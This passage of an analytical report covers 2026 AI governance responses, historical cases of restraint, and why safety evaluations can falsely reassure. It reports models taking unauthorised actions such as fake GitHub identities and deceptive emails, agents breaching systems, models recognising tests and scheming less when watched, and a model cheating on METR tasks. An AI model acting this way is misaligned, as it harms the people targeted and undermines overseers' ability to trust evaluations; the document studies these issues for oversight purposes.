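The order also had an unusual legal basis. Commerce relied partly on rules about goods and technology that might reach foreign military intelligence services, particularly in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software generally wasn't one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Even if the courts accept the government's reading, export law is much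 better suited to addressing misuse of a model by foreigners than a model's escape from an American company's own computers.

On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the change to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

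*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed, in return, to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government had in effect replaced a restriction on release with a duty to report, and Lutnick said he could restore the controls if the company broke its word.

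That threat may have affected other companies. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, although the June order gave the government no power to enforce the request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

Officials still thought advanced AI could be dangerous when they lifted the controls. That same day, the director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

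### Subpoenas and promises after the hacking incidents

The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed led to inquiries by the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC wanted marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and it planned to make top executives testify.

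Curi's source said that the FTC was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which covers unfair or deceptive conduct, so the agency has good reason to ask whether a company told customers that its models were safer than its own tests showed. The law applies less clearly to a company that describes a danger honestly and then carries on. Still, the companies can't simply refuse to answer, so outsiders could learn from these demands what each company knew and when.

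The administration's other response to the incidents relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to do four things:

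1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that was probably a response to the summer's incidents. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The companies promised to find and fix faults, but they did not promise to delay a model if they couldn't. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not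 establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could keep their promises while applying very different standards.

Five days later, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how to oversee AI. The Force first acted after an Anthropic incident in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It told all AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

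It isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the instruction. On 17 October, Clayton said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Under its reported charter, the Force is to consider whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. It is also to consider the harm that excessive regulation could do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations aren't due until February 2027.

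The visa incident was small. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete applications over about four months, while OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to many organisations' systems. The government may have reacted so quickly because its own website was involved, or because this was the first incident to come to light after Trump created the Force.

Some members of Congress want more durable rules. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give a civilian agency responsibility for frontier AI. She told CNN that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

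### Powers that states and Europe already had

California and New York had passed reporting laws before the 2026 incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. These laws make it harder to keep an incident private, but California's lets a developer continue its work after promptly reporting a danger.

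The European Union can go further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines. The US government improvised a similar power over release in June, but the EU's conditions for using its power were public before any particular model caused alarm. This is close to the transparent legal process Anthropic said it wanted.

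The EU has also postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and presented the wider package as a way to make European businesses more competitive. It was not responding to evidence that these uses had become safer. The delay did not suspend the rules for the most capable models, so it was not a general retreat on frontier AI.

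The United Kingdom has a capable testing body but no frontier AI law that would let the government act on the test results. In July 2026, its AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safeguards to test their hacking abilities. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

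The institute responded by building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring for its own tests. This was a sensible response, similar to what the developers did after their own incidents. The institute had learned something important about two of the most capable models in the world, but only their American developers or the US government could decide to restrict them.

### What the United States and China say they agreed

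Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House in September to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ slightly:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
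| Status | The two countries have established it | They have agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | They agreed to set up a channel | The same |

The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's statement used only "AI". More importantly, neither side promised to limit anything. An exchange of views and an incident channel are both ways to gather information.

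On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more practical agenda, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he warned against illusions about the countries' differences and expected them to keep competing.

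Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had proposed to Trump that their countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts.

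The leaders therefore did discuss AI by the date they had set. Bessent's account is also more specific than September's general promise to talk. What he described partly builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, and wouldn't stop either country from training a more dangerous system. The two accounts also don't show that the incident channel was working or that officials had exchanged any testing methods.

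Rivalry was also clear at the same meeting. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant who was there for a business summit, as saying that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. Chen thought early agreements on easy subjects could build trust. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

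China's domestic rules show a similar gap between concern and restraint. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The government can therefore hold back a release, but these assessments have mainly concerned the content a service produces. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework lists loss of control as a risk, but it is non-binding guidance.

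The dialogue could still matter if it reduces each side's doubt about the other, which is what prevents restraint in a stag hunt. A working incident channel would let one government tell the other that a cyberattack came from an escaped AI system and not from its own military, which could prevent a dangerous mistake. The channel would do less to show that a rival had stopped training, because each side would report only what it chose to.

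### The case for not restricting AI

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. One can make a good argument for this view while accepting that AI is dangerous. If China will build an equally dangerous system a few months later, an American pause mainly changes who has it first. An official who believes the risk estimate but thinks China is very close could reasonably decide to continue, like the leader in the earlier worked example.

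Dangerous models can also be useful for defence. The June order asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools that could find weaknesses in their systems. Suppose an American model can find such flaws four months before any foreign one can. If defenders use it at once, they have four months to repair their software before attackers catch up. They lose that head start if the government withholds the model from everyone until foreign models can do the same.

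Governments may also be bad at choosing what to restrict. If Anthropic was right about the June finding, officials took a model away from hundreds of millions of people over a capability that competitors' products also had. Anthropic believed the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the government's closed-door process a licensing regime in all but name. Smaller developers fear the process will favour the large companies that help write the rules. Pressure on closed American models could also push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which the framework doesn't cover.

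This is a strong argument against a broad restriction that one country imposes alone, but it doesn't apply equally to all four kinds of response. Requiring a developer to report an incident within a few days reduces its lead very little. The hospital example supports giving defenders early access, which is itself a restriction on release. A limit that both countries accepted and could check would not give the lead to either.

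The argument also depends on what kind of danger the evidence shows. An American lead may well help if the danger is that China will use AI for cyberattacks. It helps much less if the danger is that American developers can't control their own systems, since those systems could do harm before any rival caught up. The summer's incidents were evidence of the second danger. The June export order, the US government's most forceful action in 2026, dealt with the first, and rivalry with China was one of the government's reasons for issuing it.

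## Did accurate warnings restrain states over earlier technologies?

Before frontier AI, states that were warned about a technology held back most readily when they lost little by stopping and didn't have to rely on a rival to stop too. In January 1950 President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, although the government's scientific advisers had recommended against it. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Since December 2024, scientists have been warning against mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things.

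| | Hydrogen bomb | Ozone layer | Biological weapons | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessment said | A bomb of almost unlimited power would endanger humanity | Common industrial gases would destroy ozone | Germ weapons would add little to nuclear ones, and others could copy them | Mirror bacteria could evade immune systems and spread unchecked |
| How accurate it proved | Right about the power, too hopeful about Soviet progress | Right about the cause, too low on the damage | Right about American needs, but the Soviet Union still wanted the weapons | Unknown |
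| Who decided | President Truman | Governments, with producers lobbying them | President Nixon, then governments by treaty | Mostly researchers and funders so far |
| Belief about rivals | The Soviet Union could build the same bomb | Foreign companies would keep selling the gases | The Soviet Union probably had a programme | Nobody was known to be close |
| What followed | An American test in 1952 | Cuts, then a worldwide phase-out | The United States stopped, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded | Limits on funding, but no binding global ban |

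### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its advisers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it on 30 October. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs and could devastate hundreds of square miles. Its makers could increase its power almost without limit by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen.

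All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb, but they disagreed about how firmly to rule it out. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. They thought existing instruments could probably detect a foreign test, so a pledge might work even without inspectors.

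Without assuming Soviet restraint, the six argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack about as effectively as hydrogen bombs could. In the earlier worked example of a race, their argument amounts to saying that life under a rival's lead is less bad than people fear. If each side values it at 0.9 instead of 0.3, mutual restraint becomes stable at a 14.5% risk of catastrophe instead of 41.5%. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that is certain to race, but the gain is much smaller.

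The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the Commission reported it could not finally resolve the question, so the decision went to Truman. According to an account from Oxford University Press, the Communists had by then taken power in China, and days before the final meeting Truman learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union during the wartime bomb project. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. According to the State Department official Gordon Arneson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, and when his advisers said yes, he concluded that he had no choice. This reasoning did not require anyone to doubt the committee's description of the bomb.

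The committee was right about the bomb's power. In November 1952 the United States tested one about 700 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In August 1950, though, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* had still treated the weapon's feasibility as unknown, and a workable design came only in 1951. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build the bomb, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so the committee's warning that it might become a weapon of genocide has not come true.

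The committee was less accurate about the Soviet Union, which it thought was "by no means certain" to have the weapon within a decade. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, while Milestone Documents gives 1955. The dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The 1953 device got some of its energy from fusion, but the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb of the American type until November 1955.

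In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged the committee's advice basically correct, and the dates partly support his view. The United States tested its hydrogen bomb two years and nine months after Truman's decision. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken as long, it would have had the hydrogen bomb by about May 1956, only six months after the Soviet Union. In the meantime, it could have relied on more than a thousand atomic bombs.

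But American restraint probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet bomb. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design their bomb, later wrote that they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States never made the offer that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody knows how Stalin would have replied.

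### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Sunlight would break the CFCs apart and release chlorine (Cl), which would attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

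1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

This account of the chemistry held up, but estimates of the damage varied widely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7% of ozone would eventually be lost. It raised that estimate to more than 16% in 1979 and lowered it to 2–4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

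Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had published strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks relied on models of the whole atmosphere, not on the hole. Because governments acted on a disputed estimate of moderate harm, the strength of the science can't be the only reason they agreed.

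Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits over the very long run, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost. Roussel and colleagues use the term "Safe Harmony" for situations like this, in which a state does best by holding back even if its rival doesn't.

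Companies were slower to support limits. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped most of its work on substitutes in about 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986 and backed international limits that September. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue, and a treaty would create a market for the more expensive substitutes. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so American producers wanted foreign competitors to face limits too. Substitutes made the treaty easier to accept, but companies developed them partly because they expected restrictions.

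The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later many products that contained them, so each country that joined shrank the export market for those still outside. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend these trade restrictions as a way to enforce cooperation. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

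Large violations are also hard to hide, because scientists anywhere can measure CFCs in the air. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The ozone case shows more clearly than any of the AI cases that a warning led to restraint. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and didn't burn, so without the chemists' warning, hardly anyone would have had a reason to give them up.

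### Biological weapons

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, largely for military reasons. His advisers thought germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also warned officials that the United States was developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to retaliate with germ weapons, but Nixon gave up the stockpile without waiting for a Soviet promise.

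This was nearly the argument that the General Advisory Committee had made about the hydrogen bomb. In both cases, advisers thought the United States could let a rival have a terrible weapon because it could retaliate with a different one. Truman rejected the argument for what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, while Nixon accepted it when the United States already had hydrogen bombs.

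The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this decision into a general ban, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

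Without verification, the United States could not detect Soviet cheating, and Soviet scientists had no proof that the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought the American renunciation was a deception.

After Sverdlovsk, the United States suspected that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, but it didn't restart its own germ weapons programme because it didn't think it needed the weapons. Its decision removed the danger from American laboratories and stockpiles but did nothing to stop the larger danger growing in Soviet ones. If the United States had thought germ weapons were decisive, a treaty without inspections would probably not have held it back for long.

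### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 nearly 40 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade immune systems, predators and viruses and resist most antibiotics, so it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

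Some of these scientists had wanted to create mirror life themselves. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began work on a mirror cell in about 2018. They now want such research to stop unless compelling new evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

An earlier warning about mirror life had achieved little. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, notes that scientists had raised the danger in *Science* in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders also supported work towards mirror biological systems. The new warning came with a 299-page technical report, and several of its authors were experts who were giving up their own goal. A funder's search for the danger also contributed to the warning. Ornes, in *No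 one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying for research on the risks in 2019.

Funders supported this work before the warning, which makes it easier to estimate what they would have done without it. Ireland reports that the older projects have shrunk or ended, and that the scientists behind the warning don't think anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it won't support efforts to create mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse.

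Governments moved more slowly. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded projects at institutions that take no federal money, though it encourages similar oversight of them. It says that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

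The warning probably explains only a small part of this policy. Mirror organisms appear in a footnote to a wider ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which President Trump had ordered the year before. That ban is close to the reform that Soares, writing in 2022, thought the COVID-19 pandemic should have made easy. It came a little over six years after the pandemic began, which fits his commenter's estimate that major reforms take six to ten years.

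The most detailed objection comes from Zhu (2025), who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China. He supports a ban on creating dangerous organisms but thinks limits on basic research would be premature. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would need hundreds or thousands of different components. He suggests waiting until somebody builds a self-replicating cell from natural molecules. He argues that governments would still have time to act after that, because a mirror version would be much harder to make.

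Zhu's checkpoint resembles an if-then commitment, and scientists could already dispute whether they have reached it. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times points out that the cell isn't alive in the usual sense. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against waiting for such signs, because they expect few reliable ones and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

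Scientists can't fully check the warning about mirror bacteria without creating them, but they can test parts of it safely. Ireland describes computer simulations which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The claim that immune systems would fail to notice them is less certain, because some of the sugars that help an immune system recognise invaders come in both left- and right-handed forms.

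Restraint has so far been easiest for the final step of building a mirror organism, which nobody can yet do. Scientists give up relatively little by not building one, because mirror organisms offer hardly any known benefit beyond the scientific achievement. Mirror molecules already have medical uses, with more than 20 approved medicines containing at least one right-handed amino acid. Better tools for making such molecules could also help somebody build a mirror cell, and The Straits Times reports that scientists haven't agreed how far research toward one should go.

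Competition between states has also been weak. A mirror bacterium could kill its makers as easily as their enemies, so being first would bring no obvious advantage. Kalra and colleagues still worry that some government might reject the warning or think it could control the organism as a weapon. They want the United States to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects others are trying. Oppenheimer's committee gave similar advice about the hydrogen bomb. They also warn that working only with allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. One early sign of cooperation is the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four co-chairs include the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though all serve in a personal capacity.

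### Conditions that went with restraint

The severity of the warning doesn't explain which states held back. The hydrogen bomb committee warned of a threat to the future of humanity, and Truman rejected its advice, while governments signed the ozone treaty when the official estimate of damage was fairly low. The credentials of the people giving the warning don't explain it either. Truman ignored Oppenheimer, an insider who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and had at least as much authority as the biologists who gave up on mirror cells.

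The outcomes fit better with how much a state would lose by stopping. Substitutes for CFCs were on the way, biological weapons seemed unnecessary to a country with nuclear weapons, and mirror organisms had little use. The hydrogen bomb, by contrast, looked as if it might decide a war. In the three cases of restraint, a state or funder could also justify stopping even if no one else promised to stop.

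Verification seems to have less effect on whether one side starts holding back than on how much good that restraint does. Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme without any means of checking on the Soviet Union, and the danger grew elsewhere. The ozone treaty worked much better because scientists could detect cheating and members could penalise countries that stayed out.

Frontier AI looks more like the hydrogen bomb on most of these points. It is extremely valuable, governments believe their rivals are close, and outsiders can't measure a training run the way they can measure a gas in the air. It resembles mirror life in that a system its developers can't control would endanger them too, but that comparison will persuade only a government that believes loss of control is likely.

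Four cases are too few to show how often accurate warnings lead to restraint. Counting all but the hydrogen bomb as successes gives a rate of three in four, but even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. These four aren't a random sample, because all are prominent enough to have left a detailed public record. Favourable conditions also tend to appear together. The ozone treaty had sound chemistry, cheap substitutes, producers who stood to gain and penalties for countries that stayed out, so its success doesn't show which of these an AI treaty could do without.

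## When does an assessment reassure falsely?

An assessment reassures falsely when it understates the danger and so leads someone to take a step that nobody should take. An AI developer, for example, might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. In 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences underestimated ozone loss, but this did little harm because governments agreed to cut CFCs anyway. False reassurance about AI may be a growing problem, because newer models are better at recognising tests and benefit more from extra computing power, which many tests don't provide.

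### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 20% of new systems are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and passes 90% of the safe ones. A system that passes has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. If many dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 30% of all dangerous systems. A system that passes would then have a 16.3% chance of being dangerous, not much below the 20% chance before the test. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 systems.

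| Test | Result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance that a system with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | Fail | 160 | 80 | 66.7% |
| Catches 80% | Pass | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Catches 30% | Fail | 60 | 80 | 42.9% |
| Catches 30% | Pass | 140 | 720 | 16.3% |

Failing the better test multiplies the odds of danger by 8, while passing it divides them by only 4.5. For the weaker test, the figures are 3 and 1.3.

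Suppose a developer releases a system only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 10%. Without a test, the developer would release none of the 1,000. If it wrongly believes that the weaker test catches 80% of dangerous systems, it will release all 860 that pass, including 140 dangerous ones. The assessment would then have led the developer to release systems it should have held back.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* why passing a safety test is usually weaker evidence than failing one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that doesn't complete it may either lack the ability or need instructions, tools or extra training that the testers haven't found. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound.

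*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that can't do an easy test task is probably safe in that respect, while one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can't answer basic biology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, but many harmless models can answer them. Suppose 20% of systems are dangerous, and a test flags 99% of those and half of the safe ones. A system the test clears then has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and one it flags has about a 33% chance. But easy tests stop being reassuring once most models can do the tasks, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. Developers then need harder tests, and a model's failure at a hard task is more difficult to interpret.

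### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

Barnett and Thiergart report that in one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited a common kind of software flaw in only 5% of cases. When other researchers gave the model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71% of cases on its first attempt and in all of them with repeated attempts.

Limits on computing power can hide abilities too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates models by the length of hacking task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that the best models managed tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens per task. No model finished a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

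Newer models gained more from the larger computing budget, so a test with a fixed budget may understate the abilities of each generation more than those of the last. On a set of health questions, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes similar experiments as a conservative lower bound, partly because they used only one fairly simple set of supporting software.

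A model may also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the skill testers care about. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. But the model got stuck on sections involving ordinary computer systems, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### Models that recognise a test

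Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Their scores mean that, given one record of each kind, they would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results don't show how often they consider the question unprompted, nor do they show whether the models then behave differently.

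Some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In September 2025 they reported that training had made models less likely to take covert actions in tests, but also more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about whether they were being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, conclude that at least part of the improvement depended on this awareness, so the tests can't establish how much the training would help in ordinary use.

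Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If the test setting reduces its scheming by 20 percentage points, it will scheme 25% of the time in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would make the 5% figure more precise without revealing the problem.

A model's output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. In one of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Opus 4.7's output mentioned recognising the test in about 9% of transcripts. When Anthropic examined a model's internal representations, it found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a widely used coding test and in under 1% of real conversations. The 9% and 26% figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, and an internal sign of recognition doesn't prove that the model acted on it.

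A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Researchers also use the term "evaluation awareness" for several things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

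### One set of tests, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same data. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in a skilled person's time, that the model can complete half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task didn't allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

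| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given, and beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the task as intended, but it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat.

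METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model would not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would think it rested on a much firmer measurement than it did.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, because the company would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR might become more worried if later models had far fewer visible faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Assessors therefore need to see how the developer trained and monitored a model to tell whether a cleaner record reflects better behaviour.

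Readers also depend on what a developer lets an assessor publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's report, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. But if a developer did block alarming conclusions, the public might see only the reassuring reports.

### Results that newer models overtake

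In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI could help novices do laboratory biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

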